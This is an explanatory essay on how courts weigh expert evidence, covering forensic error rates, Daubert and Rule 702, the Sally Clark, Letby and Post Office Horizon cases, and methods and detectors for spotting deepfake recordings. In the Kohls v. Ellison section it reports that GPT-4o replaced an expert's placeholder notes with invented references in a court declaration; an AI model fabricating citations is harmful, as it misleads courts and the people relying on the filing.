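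Even good DNA analysis has an error rate, because analysts can swap tubes, contaminate a sample or misreport a result. PCAST notes that such mistakes are much more likely than a chance match. The FBI therefore requires the laboratories in its national database to run contamination controls and to test their analysts twice a year. If the probability of a chance match is one in a billion and one report in 10,000 involves swapped samples, the risk that the evidence points to the wrong person comes almost entirely from the swaps, and a smaller match probability would barely reduce it.

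## How courts choose between experts they cannot check

In American courts, the judge first decides whether the jury should hear from an examiner, a task lawyers call gatekeeping, and the jury then decides how much of the testimony to believe. Even an accurate error rate for the examiner does not settle the judge's decision. Few judges have scientific training, so most are in the position of Goldman's novice, ruling on reasoning they cannot follow.

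### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

In 1923 a federal appeals court in Washington heard the case of James Frye, a murder defendant who wanted an expert to testify that changes in his blood pressure showed he was telling the truth. The judges excluded the testimony because a method had to have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Under this Frye test, a judge only has to find out what the relevant specialists think of a method, without assessing the science. The result can therefore depend on which specialists the judge asks. Forensic dentists generally accepted bite-mark comparison, so a judge who asked only them would have admitted it as evidence.

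In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court dropped the Frye test for federal courts, which had asked whether an expert's field generally accepted a method. Judges now had to ask whether the method was sound. The Court suggested that they consider whether it had been tested and peer reviewed, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. Koehler (2018) calls this guidance sensible but vague, since a judge has no obvious way to tell when an error rate is low enough. He advises judges to look to the broader scientific community, which comes close to the Frye test with a larger field.

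Later rulings let trial judges choose which Daubert factors matter in a case. An appeal court may overturn their decisions only for abuse of discretion, so two judges can reach opposite conclusions about the same method and both rulings can stand. Some states, including New York and Illinois, still use the Frye test.

Since 2000, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 has explicitly required that an expert have sufficient facts or data, use reliable methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Many federal courts ignored parts of this, according to Capra (2024), who advised the committee that drafts the rules. When an expert had too little data or misapplied a method, these courts treated the problem as a question of weight, which is for the jury to decide, and admitted the testimony. An amendment that took effect in December 2023 requires the side offering the expert to show the judge that the testimony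 "more likely than not" meets every condition. It also requires that the expert's opinion reflect a reliable application of the method. In a note quoted in Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony*, the committee calls the courts' earlier practice "an incorrect application" of the rule.

Forensic science was one reason for the 2023 amendment to Rule 702, which governs expert testimony. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, Capra recalls that the PCAST report convinced him that something had to be done about forensic testimony. When someone asked whether the committee could "change a comma" to justify a long note on forensic reliability, he had to point out that notes may only explain real changes to the text. The amended rule gives judges a clear reason to stop an examiner from claiming more than a method can support,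 but no guidance on recognising such a claim. Draft Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's conditions to some machine output.

### How well judges apply the tests

In *Asking the Gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 American state judges, who overwhelmingly supported the gatekeeping role. Only 5 per cent showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to being proved wrong, and 4 per cent did so for error rate.

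Judges may have improved since then. CSAFE's *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021) summarises a survey of 164 judges from 39 states, who rated DNA the most reliable forensic evidence and bite marks and shoeprints the least, which broadly matches the research. They still underestimated the error rates of most methods, though less than lawyers or laypeople did. Judges with more training reported excluding more evidence. We can't conclude from the survey that training made them stricter, since strict judges may seek out more training, and all 164 had attended courses at the National Judicial College.

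Rulings on expert testimony depend on who objects as well as on the science. The law professor Michael Risinger reviewed published decisions from the first years after Daubert and found that companies being sued usually won their challenges to the other side's experts, while criminal defendants almost always lost theirs. Defendants who rely on public defenders often can't pay even one scientist to help prepare a challenge, while a drug company can pay several.

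Courts also admitted weak forensic methods because earlier courts had done so. In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California court accepted dentists' evidence about unusually clear bite marks on a victim's nose. Later courts cited the case when they admitted much poorer marks. In 2000 a federal judge in Indiana accepted fingerprint comparison partly because lawyers had tested it for about a century "in adversarial proceedings with the highest possible stakes". But a conviction doesn't prove that a match was right. *Up to the courts* (Skene, 2018) retells a judge's story about an expert who made the same mistake more openly. When the judge asked for his error rate, he said it was zero because every defendant he had testified against had been convicted.

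Courts have good reason to follow precedent, since they could not hold a new inquiry into fingerprints at every trial. But the first court to rule on a method usually has the least research to go on, and its decision can outlast the research that contradicts it. In Louisiana, a jury convicted Jimmie Duncan of first-degree murder in 1998, partly on the evidence of the forensic dentist Michael West. The National Academy of Sciences criticised bite-mark evidence in 2009. *Louisiana Supreme Court Frees Death Row Prisoner* (Webster, 2026) reports that the state's supreme court did not uphold the decision to overturn Duncan's conviction until June 2026, when one justice called the evidence "scientifically indefensible". Duncan was the tenth prisoner to go free after a conviction that relied in part on West and the pathologist Steven Hayne.

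### Sally Clark and the one in 73 million

The English solicitor Sally Clark lost two baby sons, one in 1996 and one in 1998, and prosecutors charged her with murdering both. At her trial in 1999 the paediatrician Roy Meadow cited a large study of sudden infant deaths. In families with no smoker, a wage earner and a mother over 26, it put the chance of such a death at one in 8,543. To get the chance of two deaths in one family, Meadow multiplied the figure by itself:

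(1 ÷ 8,543) × (1 ÷ 8,543) = 1 ÷ 72,982,849, or about one in 73 million.

He said that, with some 700,000 births a year in Britain, this would happen by chance about once in a hundred years. The jury convicted her by ten votes to two.

Multiplying the two chances is valid only if a second death is no more or less likely after a first. Siblings share genes and a home, so whatever killed one baby may threaten the next. The mathematician Ray Hill later estimated that a second cot death is five to ten times more likely after a first. A factor of ten raises the chance from one in 73 million to about one in 7.3 million.

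Correcting the multiplication would still not have made the figure useful, because it answers the wrong question. Jurors could easily take it as the chance that Clark was innocent. Once two babies in a family have died, two natural deaths must be compared with the alternative, and mothers who murder two babies are also extremely rare:

odds of innocence = P(two natural deaths) ÷ P(two murders).

Hill estimated that double cot deaths outnumber double murders by between 4.5 and 9 to 1. On those figures, the chance that Sally Clark's two sons died naturally was between 82 and 90 per cent before considering the medical evidence. His estimates rest on few cases, but even a large error would not bring the odds close to 73 million to one against her.

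Seeing the flaw in Meadow's figure takes no medical knowledge. Meadow was an eminent paediatrician speaking about probability, and the jury heard no statistician who could correct him with equal authority. The trial judge warned jurors not to convict on statistics. In 2000 the Court of Appeal accepted that the figure was flawed but upheld the convictions, calling the other evidence overwhelming. The Royal Statistical Society said publicly in 2001 that the figure had no statistical basis. Clark won a further appeal in January 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results showing bacteria in her second son's body. The judges added that the statistics alone would probably have been enough to overturn the convictions.

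### Shaken baby syndrome

Clark's case depended on an error that any statistician could identify. In shaken baby cases, the relevant experts disagree. For decades, many doctors concluded that a child had been violently shaken if they found bleeding around the brain, bleeding at the back of the eyes, and brain swelling. Many also believed that the child would collapse at once, so the last adult with the child must have done it. Prosecutors could therefore use medical evidence alone to argue that a crime had occurred, what had caused the injuries, and who was responsible.

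Researchers cannot shake babies to test the shaken baby diagnosis directly. Most studies instead compare children whom doctors classified as abused with children they did not, but doctors often based that classification on the same three findings the diagnosis relies on. A Swedish government agency that assesses medical evidence reviewed 30 studies in 2016, rated none of them high quality, and found too little evidence to say how accurate the diagnosis is. Experiments with dolls in the 1980s suggested that shaking alone produces much smaller forces than hitting a baby's head on a surface.

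Many paediatricians reject this criticism. In 2018, medical societies in several countries endorsed a statement that doctors diagnose abusive head trauma, their newer name for shaken baby syndrome, after ruling out other causes and never from the three findings alone. These paediatricians also point to adults who have confessed to shaking a child who had these injuries. Critics answer that some confessed only after investigators told them the medical evidence had already proved they did it. The doll experiments also have limits, since nobody knows exactly how much force an infant's brain can bear.

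A court that admits evidence only if experts generally accept it must first decide which experts to count. Child-abuse paediatricians mostly accept the diagnosis of shaken baby syndrome, while many biomechanical engineers doubt that shaking alone can cause the injuries attributed to it. In November 2025 New Jersey's supreme court excluded testimony that shaking without impact had caused such injuries, because biomechanical engineers did not generally accept that it could. If the court had counted only paediatricians, it would probably have admitted the testimony.

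Robert Roberson has been on death row in Texas since 2003 for the murder of his two-year-old daughter Nikki. His lawyers say she died of undiagnosed pneumonia, made worse by medicines that suppress breathing. Prosecutors point to signs of blows to her head. In October 2025 the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals halted his execution. It told the trial court to reconsider his case in light of the appeals court's 2024 decision to grant Andrew Roark a new trial in a similar case.

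Progress since then has been slow. KTBB's *New development for death row inmate* reported in June 2026 that the state had missed a deadline for its written arguments and asked for more time. KTBB's *Roberson's lawyers push for new hearing* reported that on 4 December 2026 his lawyers told the court that prosecutors had dropped a similar Texas case against Chandler Horak in September. Roberson's lawyers were still waiting for a date for an evidence hearing. They had earlier told the court about a Georgia defendant, Danyel Smith, who won a new trial in July. These cases show that courts increasingly doubt the diagnosis, but the lawyers chose them to help Roberson, and neither establishes how Nikki died.

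### Rival panels in the Letby case

Lucy Letby was a nurse in the neonatal unit of the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England. In 2023 a jury convicted her of murdering seven babies and of seven attempted murders. Bond Solon's *Expert credibility in the Letby Court of Appeal ruling* reports that the jury acquitted her on two further counts and could not agree on six. A second jury convicted her of another attempted murder in 2024, and she is serving 15 whole-life terms. The case depended heavily on how doctors interpreted the babies' records.

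The prosecution's best evidence against Lucy Letby was two sets of blood tests, taken about eight months apart. When the pancreas makes insulin, it also makes a similar amount of a substance called C-peptide. Babies F and L had high insulin and low C-peptide, so the prosecution said that someone had given them manufactured insulin. UnHerd's *The flaws in the Lucy Letby case* (2024) calls this evidence Letby's biggest problem and much stronger than the evidence that she had killed other babies by injecting air. The jury returned its first guilty verdicts on the counts for these two babies. Letby accepted in court that someone had given them insulin, but denied that she had.

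Her supporters now dispute the premise she conceded. According to Private Eye, a British magazine that has campaigned on her behalf, a peer-reviewed paper of April 2026 found that premature babies can have very high ratios of insulin to C-peptide without receiving any insulin. Geoff Chase and Helen Shannon, who wrote it, are helping with her application for a review, so they have a stake in the answer. If they are right, the judge misled the jury when he said that the results meant someone had "undoubtedly" given the babies manufactured insulin.

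The defence's other strong point is that prosecution experts relied on a 1989 paper about air bubbles in babies' blood vessels that its co-author, the neonatologist Shoo Lee, says they misread. In February 2025 Lee presented the findings of a panel of 14 specialists, who found no medical evidence that anyone had murdered the babies and pointed to natural causes and poor care. AusDoc's *Lawyers attack top doctors’ expert report* reports that lawyers for the babies' families called these findings flawed. The panel's joint findings also shouldn't be counted as 14 independent opinions. But the prosecution's experts had a similar problem, since one of its two main paediatricians had the job of reviewing the other's conclusions.

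In *Lucy Letby v R* (2024), the Court of Appeal refused Letby permission to appeal. Her lawyers had attacked the credibility of the leading prosecution expert, Dewi Evans, but the court agreed with the trial judge that this was a matter for the jury. English judges have often left such questions to the jury, much as American judges did before the 2023 amendment. The Court of Appeal also rejected Lee's evidence, saying that no prosecution expert had diagnosed injected air from skin colour alone.

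Lucy Letby's convictions still stand at the end of 2026. The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which can send a case back to the appeal court, received a preliminary application in February 2025. It was still receiving expert reports in January 2026, according to its *Chair's statement on Lucy Letby application review* (2026). It will refer the case only if new evidence or argument creates a real possibility that the appeal court would not uphold a conviction. In July it told the Metropolitan Police to investigate one aspect of the case. Hits Radio understands this to be an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from his evidence (*'One specific aspect' of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at*).

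IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026) reports that Lucy Letby's lawyers asked for an urgent review in November because of reported safety concerns about the clinical work of Peter Hindmarsh, the prosecution's insulin expert. They say the defence should have been told about the concerns. If the concerns are true, jurors might have trusted him less, but the blood results would be unchanged. A public inquiry found in September that the hospital had completely failed to protect the babies, according to CBS News' *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented*. The inquiry took the convictions as its starting point, so its findings are not further evidence of guilt.

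### The Post Office and the computer nobody could question

The British Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, made by Fujitsu, in thousands of branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts used Horizon's figures to convict more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. Many of those convicted had used their own money to cover losses that did not exist.

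The Post Office relied on Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, to tell courts that its Horizon system worked. He knew Horizon as well as anyone, but his employer had built it and profited from it. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that Jenkins had known of bugs and not told the courts. Jenkins later told a public inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him. Even a candid engineer would have been a poor safeguard, because few people outside Fujitsu knew enough to contradict him.

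The law also made Horizon harder to challenge. Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament dropped the requirement after the Law Commission, which advises it on law reform, argued that it was hard to meet for complex systems and did little to expose errors. Courts went back to presuming that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it was not. A subpostmaster therefore had to produce some evidence of a fault before the Post Office had to prove that the computer was working, but Fujitsu held the fault records.

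The presumption makes sense for a clock or a set of scales, which either side can examine and which usually fail visibly. It works badly for a large accounting system, where a bug can affect one branch on one night and leave no sign that a shopkeeper would recognise. Paul Marshall, a barrister, and a group of computer scientists proposed that the side relying on a computer should first disclose its known bugs, error reports and security standards. The Ministry of Justice asked the public in early 2025 how to change the law, but the presumption was still in force at the end of that year. The ministry also had to decide which systems any new rule should cover, since requiring proof that every phone and cash machine was reliable would slow down ordinary trials.

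A civil suit by 555 subpostmasters exposed the faults in Horizon. Their expert obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, and in 2019 the judge found that bugs could have caused the shortfalls. Appeal judges quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024, because reviewing the cases one by one would have taken years. Ministers accepted that this might clear some guilty people.

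### Invented references in Kohls v. Ellison

Christopher Kohls, a political satirist, and a state legislator sued to block a Minnesota law against using deepfakes to influence elections. To defend the law, the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, filed a declaration in November 2024 from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for another. Hancock explained that he had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to help draft it. He had left himself notes to add references later, and the model had replaced the notes with invented references.

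Kohls's lawyers found the mistake when they looked for the cited articles. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and did not let Ellison file a corrected one, because the false citations had destroyed Hancock's credibility with the court. Hancock stood by the substance of his opinions, and nobody showed that they were wrong. More worrying, the opposing lawyers could check a reference in minutes but could not so easily check his judgement about how deepfakes affect voters. If every citation had been real, the court would probably have admitted his declaration.

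### Do the remedies work?

An expert whom the judge appoints has no client to please. American federal judges have long had the power to appoint one but seldom use it. When Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed judges around 1990, only about a fifth had ever done so, most of them once. The judges were generally satisfied, and they almost always decided the disputed question as their expert advised. This may mean the experts were right, but it also means that a judge who appoints one expert has nearly handed over the decision. If that expert shares a mistaken belief with the rest of the field, the judge is less likely to hear an objection. For example, an English court that appointed a paediatrician in 1999 might well have chosen Roy Meadow, who gave flawed statistical evidence at Sally Clark's murder trial that year.

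Judges can instead question the rival experts together, a practice common in Australia and known as hot-tubbing. The experts usually meet first to list what they agree on, then answer the same questions side by side, so an expert who bluffs does so in front of another who can recognise it. Judges who have tried it, in Australia and in a small English pilot, mostly said that it saved time and made the issues clearer. But they were describing their own satisfaction, and researchers have not been able to check whether the verdicts were correct. The Australian law professor Gary Edmond warns that the practice can make courts more confident in experts without making the experts more reliable. It would also have been little help to a subpostmaster whose expert had not seen the error log.

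A register of approved experts can keep out frauds such as Gene Morrison, an Englishman with bought qualifications who gave evidence or reports in some 700 cases before a court jailed him in 2007. The Netherlands has assessed experts for a national register since 2010, while Britain's voluntary register closed in 2009 after losing government funding. But a register has the same weakness as any other credential, and Meadow, Evans and the FBI's hair examiners could all easily have joined one.

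Statistical review has a better record, though a narrow one. In 2003, a Dutch court sentenced the nurse Lucia de Berk to life in prison after an expert calculated a one in 342 million chance that she had been present at so many deaths and emergencies by coincidence. The statistician Richard Gill and colleagues allowed for some nurses seeing more emergencies than others and got about one in 26. A court acquitted her in 2010. Statisticians could repeat the calculation because the method and figures were available to anyone. They would be less helpful in judging whether a stain on a baby's skin came from injected air.

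Some remedies aim to correct the imbalance between prosecution and defence. University of Liverpool's *Lucy Letby case* (2025) raises the concern that prosecutors without medical training may come to favour experts whose opinions fit their account of events. Tottenham (2026), in *Expert Evidence on Trial*, calls for legal aid to pay for defence experts on equal terms, a code for experts, and joint reports. Funding alone would not have settled the Letby trial, where the defence had instructed a medical expert but did not call him. In a mock-jury experiment, the psychologists Lora Levett and Margaret Kovera found that an opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert evidence in general, but no better at telling good science from bad.

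### How long the corrections took

Defenders of the present system reply that it found these errors. In Daubert, the Supreme Court named "vigorous cross-examination" as a proper way to attack weak evidence. An experiment by Jacqueline Austin and Kovera gives this some support. Mock jurors were better at spotting a study without a control group when a lawyer's questions explained why a control group mattered. But the lawyer has to know what to ask, and in most of these cases the defence did not have the document that would have told them.

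| Case | Trial or filing | Correction | What helped to expose the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally Clark | 1999 | 2003 | Undisclosed hospital test results |
| Lucia de Berk | 2003 | 2010 | Outside statisticians and doctors |
| Seema Misra, subpostmaster | 2010 | 2021 | Records disclosed in a civil suit |
| Andrew Roark | 2000 | 2024 | Changed medical opinion |
| Jimmie Duncan | 1998 | 2026 | Defence experts on bite marks |
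| Hancock's declaration | November 2024 | January 2025 | Opposing lawyers checking references |

The quickest correction came in a case where the other side could check the evidence without an expert. The others took between three and 28 years, and most needed volunteers, campaigners or a lawsuit with hundreds of claimants. Clark was released after more than three years in prison and died in 2007, aged 42. The table covers only errors that people discovered, so nobody can use it to work out how many remain.

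Reviews are slow. The Justice Gap (2026) reports a growing backlog at the Criminal Cases Review Commission, with more complex cases waiting over two years. The 2024 law on Horizon left out cases brought by Britain's benefits department, which prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's help. The department's reviews of those cases were still unfinished in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

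## Telling genuine recordings from generated ones

Christopher Kohls's lawyers exposed the invented references in Hancock's declaration by looking them up. Nobody can look up whether a conversation took place, so a court that doubts a recording may have to ask someone to examine it. Examiners look for a forger's mistakes and for traces that a real camera or microphone leaves in a file. AI generators make fewer mistakes every year, so examiners increasingly depend on the traces of real capture, which survive best in the original file.

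### Examining a file

Suppose one side in a lawsuit offers a phone video of a man making a threat, and the man denies making the threat. A forensic examiner first asks for the phone and the original file. A copy sent through a messaging app is much less useful, because the app usually compresses the video again and discards most of the data about how the phone made it. The examiner then calculates a hash, a short number that depends on every bit of the file, so that anyone can later check that the file has not changed.

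The quickest checks are of the file's metadata and structure. The metadata should give a phone model, software version and time that fit the account of how the recording was made. A video file also consists of labelled blocks, which different phones write in different orders, so the examiner can record a test video on the same model and compare the two files. A mismatch is good evidence that a program has re-saved the file, though people often do this for innocent reasons, such as trimming the start. A match is weaker evidence that the recording is genuine, because anyone can rewrite metadata with free tools and a careful forger can copy the structure too.

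Compression leaves a subtler trace. To shrink a photo, the JPEG format splits it into blocks of eight by eight pixels, turns each block into numbers that describe its patterns, divides those numbers by fixed steps and rounds the results. Suppose a camera uses a step of 5 for one of these numbers. When a program opens the photo, that number can only be a multiple of 5. If someone saves the photo again with a step of 3, dividing by 3 and rounding turns 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 into 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10. The values 1, 4, 6 and 9 are missing, and a photo saved only once would have no such gaps. Real photos show the gaps less cleanly, but if they appear everywhere except around one face, someone probably pasted the face in. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, points out in GovTech's *Keeping Deepfakes Out of Court May Take Shared Effort*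 that AI systems also compress JPEGs differently from cameras.

Each camera sensor has a noise pattern of its own. Because of tiny flaws in manufacture, some pixels respond to light slightly more strongly than others, so each one records roughly

light × (1 + *k*) + random noise,

where *k* is a small number that stays the same for that pixel in every picture. An examiner who has the phone takes a few dozen pictures with it, filters out the scene and averages what remains. The random noise cancels out, which leaves an estimate of *k* for every pixel. If the noise in the disputed video correlates strongly with this pattern, the video probably came from that phone. If one patch of the frame lacks the pattern, someone may have altered it.

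Sensor noise is one of the few traces with a measured error rate. In 2009 Miroslav Goljan, Jessica Fridrich and Tomáš Filler tested how well it links pictures to cameras, using more than a million images from 6,896 cameras. With a threshold that wrongly linked a picture to a camera about once in 40,000 comparisons, the method missed about 2.4 per cent of true links. But phones now merge several exposures, blur backgrounds and steady shaky video in software, all of which disturb the noise pattern. In 2021 Massimo Iuliani and colleagues found that some recent phone models produced unexpectedly many false links, so a court should not rely on the 2009 figures for a new phone.

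The examiner also checks the geometry of the scene. Lines that are parallel in the real kitchen, such as the edges of the worktop and the floor tiles, should converge on one vanishing point in the picture. A line from any point on a shadow through the matching point on the object leads back to the lamp, so these lines should all meet at one point, whatever surface the shadow falls on. Farid said in early 2024 that AI often got both shadows and vanishing points wrong. Generators have been developed for almost three more years since then, so correct shadows are now weaker evidence that a picture is real.

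A room adds a faint echo and steady background noise to a recording, and a jump in either can show where someone cut the recording or inserted words. Mains electricity can also add a hum, at about 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. The exact frequency drifts as demand changes, and the drift is the same across a whole grid. An examiner can compare the hum in a long recording with a log of the grid's frequency, such as the one the Metropolitan Police has kept in London, and work out when it was made. However, many recordings contain no usable hum. A forger can also play a cloned voice through a loudspeaker in a kitchen and record it there, which adds a genuine echo and perhaps a hum.

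The examiner can also compare the video with genuine recordings of the same person. According to GovTech, a face swap usually copies only the area from cheek to cheek and from eyebrow to chin, so the ears are still those of the person originally filmed. Faked speech may not match the mouth, for example when the lips stay open on a *b* or a *p*. Experts prepare profiles of how prominent politicians move their heads and stress their words. This takes a lot of footage, which rarely exists for the parties to a custody dispute.

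### What an examination can establish

After analyzing a recording, an examiner can give an opinion on whether it is authentic or altered based on any irregularities, according to NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025), a guide from an American association of court leaders. Showing that a file is altered is easier than showing that it is authentic. One clear irregularity, such as two halves of a sentence with different room echoes, can establish that someone edited the file. Clean checks cannot prove that a file is genuine, however many there are, because a forger may have avoided every trace the examiner knows. When the checks are clean, a careful examiner will therefore write only that there is no sign of editing and that the file is consistent with having been recorded on a particular phone.

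That cautious conclusion is much stronger if the examiner has the phone, because a forger would have had to fake the sensor pattern, the file structure and the phone's own logs without contradictions. If only a compressed copy exists, nearly all of these checks are weaker and the examiner may have to call the result inconclusive. The court may then have to rely on ordinary evidence. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes an Iowa case of this kind, in which police never found the device but the victim recognised her bedroom, her clothes and the tattoo on the man's hand.

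A full examination takes at least hours and often days, which a court can usually wait for but the public does not. *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (PYMNTS, 2026), which relays a New York Times profile, reports that Farid told a class at Berkeley that the half-life of an average social media post is under 90 seconds. "Within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over," he said.

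### How well people judge by looking and listening

Judges and jurors usually see or hear a recording without any of these tools. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier tested how well people do without them by asking 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026).

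| Medium | Accuracy | More common error |
|---|---|---|
| Images | At chance | Accepting fakes as genuine |
| Audio | At chance | Accepting fakes as genuine |
| Video | Below chance | Dismissing genuine items as fake |
| Text | Below chance | Dismissing genuine items as fake |

A tendency to say "genuine" or "fake" is different from an ability to tell the two apart. Someone who calls 70 per cent of all images genuine, whatever they show, will correctly judge 70 per cent of the genuine ones and 30 per cent of the fakes, an average of 50 per cent. In court, a tendency to say "genuine" would favour whoever offers a fake photo or voice recording, and a tendency to say "fake" would harm whoever offers a genuine video.

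Legal training did not help participants tell genuine recordings from generated ones, and their confidence was almost useless as a guide to their accuracy. They were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately. Taking the test made them less confident, but the drop had little to do with how well each person had done. A juror's certainty that a video is fake is therefore little reason for other jurors to agree.

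The evidence that people do worse than chance is weaker than the evidence that they do badly. The test used only 28 items across four media, so a few polished fakes or odd-looking genuine clips could have pulled the score below half. Testing more people would not fix an unrepresentative set of items. Earlier research points to results near chance. In 2024, Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 papers and found an average accuracy of about 56 per cent, not significantly better than guessing. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, who could not reliably distinguish news written by any of six language models from news written by people.

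All these tests are harder than a trial in one respect, because participants could not ask where an item came from or question the person who supplied it. Wang and colleagues want courts to examine an item's origin and technical traces once the other side gives a specific reason to suspect AI, without treating any one tool as decisive.

Brief training can help people spot generated faces. Katie Gray and colleagues (2025) asked people to pick out computer-generated faces. Ordinary participants spotted 31 per cent of the fakes, and people with an exceptional memory for faces spotted 41 per cent. Among those who first took a five-minute lesson on common faults, the figures were 51 and 64 per cent. But the lesson taught the faults of an older kind of generator and may be of little use once those faults disappear.

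### How good the examiners are

Nobody seems to have published a black-box study of media examiners comparable to the FBI's studies of fingerprints and bullets. Media examiners' error rate on modern fakes is therefore unknown, although there are published figures for individual tools such as sensor noise analysis. In the closest study, from 2021, Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror gave 53 digital forensics examiners the same evidence file. Those who had read background material suggesting that the suspect was innocent found fewer traces than the others, and examiners with the same background information often disagreed. The file did not involve deepfakes, but the result suggests that media examiners need the same protection from case information as fingerprint examiners.

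*Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (MacDermott, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 59 people who work in or around digital forensics, most of them in Britain. Only 22 per cent were confident that they could detect a deepfake, and 71 per cent said that their employer had given them no guidance on the subject. More than 40 per cent had never or almost never encountered manipulated media at work. Academics were the largest group, and only four respondents called themselves digital forensic consultants, so the survey is weak evidence about the few specialists whom courts would hire. Confidence is also a poor measure of skill, as Wang's participants showed, but the lack of guidance is a problem however skilled people are.

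Farid is among the best-known of those specialists. By June 2026 he had begun to fail his own tests, according to PYMNTS. "I feel like I'm going blind," he said. But in the lecture he told students that he remained confident in his abilities, though each investigation takes time. The two statements are consistent because a full examination relies on measurements that he could never have made by eye, so he can still do one even though his eyes no longer help him much. He had earlier told GovTech that a good analyst has "dozens and dozens of techniques". A court still has only his word and that of a few colleagues that the full examination works as well as it used to.

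Companies that make generators are more pessimistic. IBTimes UK reported that in October 2026 OpenAI and Meta warned about deepfakes in American courts, and OpenAI said that courts may have no reliable way to spot them. Some examiners disagree. In 2024 Daniel Capra, the adviser to the federal rules committee, relied on the view of Grant Fredericks, who runs Forensic Video Solutions. According to e-Discovery Team's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence* (2024), Fredericks thought that an examiner's tools could expose fake videos, and that the person offering one would be unable to answer basic questions about who made it, when and with what technology. The article objects that Capra had only one expert for this view, and that the website of Fredericks's company mentioned no new technology.

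Fredericks's point about basic questions will probably hold up better than his point about tools, because better generators do not help a forger explain where a file came from. But such questions catch only forgers who did not start from a real recording. The mother in the British custody case had doctored a real call, so she could have truthfully said when she recorded it and on what device.

### Detectors on real files

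A detector learns from thousands of genuine and generated files, then scores new ones according to which group they resemble. It takes seconds, costs little and can be used without training, so it could in principle close much of the verification gap. But detectors learn patterns specific to the generators in their training data, and may miss files from others. OpenAI announced an image detector in May 2024, in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*. It recognised about 98 per cent of images from the company's own DALL·E 3 and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5 per cent of images made without AI, but it flagged only 5 to 10 per cent of images from other companies' generators.

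Files that circulate online are even harder to judge. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, published by Nuria Chandra and colleagues in March 2025, is a collection of suspect files that people posted or sent in for checking during 2024. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The team tested freely available detectors on the collection, using a measure on which a perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Scores were lower than in older laboratory tests by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images, a drop that would leave a nearly perfect detector close to guessing.

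Commercial detectors did better. The best were right about 78 per cent of the time for video, 82 per cent for images and 89 per cent for audio, but they still fell short of human forensic analysts. Companies have since retrained their products and generators have improved, so these figures may not hold for a recording made in late 2026. The test does show that good results on laboratory files are a poor guide to performance on files from the internet, and buyers might not learn this from a detector's advertised accuracy.

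### What an alarm is worth

Even when a detector's error rates are known, the share of its alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common fakes are. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine files. If 2 per cent of 10,000 files are fake, it flags 180 of the 200 fakes and 490 of the 9,800 genuine files, so only 180 of its 670 alarms, about 27 per cent, are correct. If 30 per cent of the files are fake, about 89 per cent of its alarms are correct.

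| Share of files that are fake | Fakes flagged, of 10,000 files | Genuine files flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 350 | 89% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

By Goldman's arithmetic, an alarm from this detector multiplies the odds that a recording is fake by 18 (0.90 ÷ 0.05), so odds of 2 to 98 become 36 to 98.

It is hard to know which row of the table applies. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reports Farid's estimate that half of widely viewed online content is fake, which would put viral posts in the bottom row. The share among court exhibits is probably far lower. IBTimes UK reported that only 15 of 931 American judges in one survey had faced a deepfake challenge, though that count would miss forgeries nobody challenged. The detector would therefore be a poor way to screen every exhibit,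 since most of its alarms would be false accusations against honest people. It would be more useful for checking a file that someone already has good reason to doubt.

A clean result is also more reassuring when fakes are rare. If 2 per cent of the files tested are fake, about one in 470 of those that pass is fake, compared with about one in 23 if 30 per cent are fake. A court is most likely to use a detector when fakes are that common, and a one in 23 risk is too high for a file that could decide a criminal trial.

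A second detector, like a second expert, helps only if it makes different mistakes. An alarm from a fully independent detector would raise the probability that the recording is generated from 27 per cent to about 87, but two detectors trained on similar files may both misjudge the same heavily compressed phone call.

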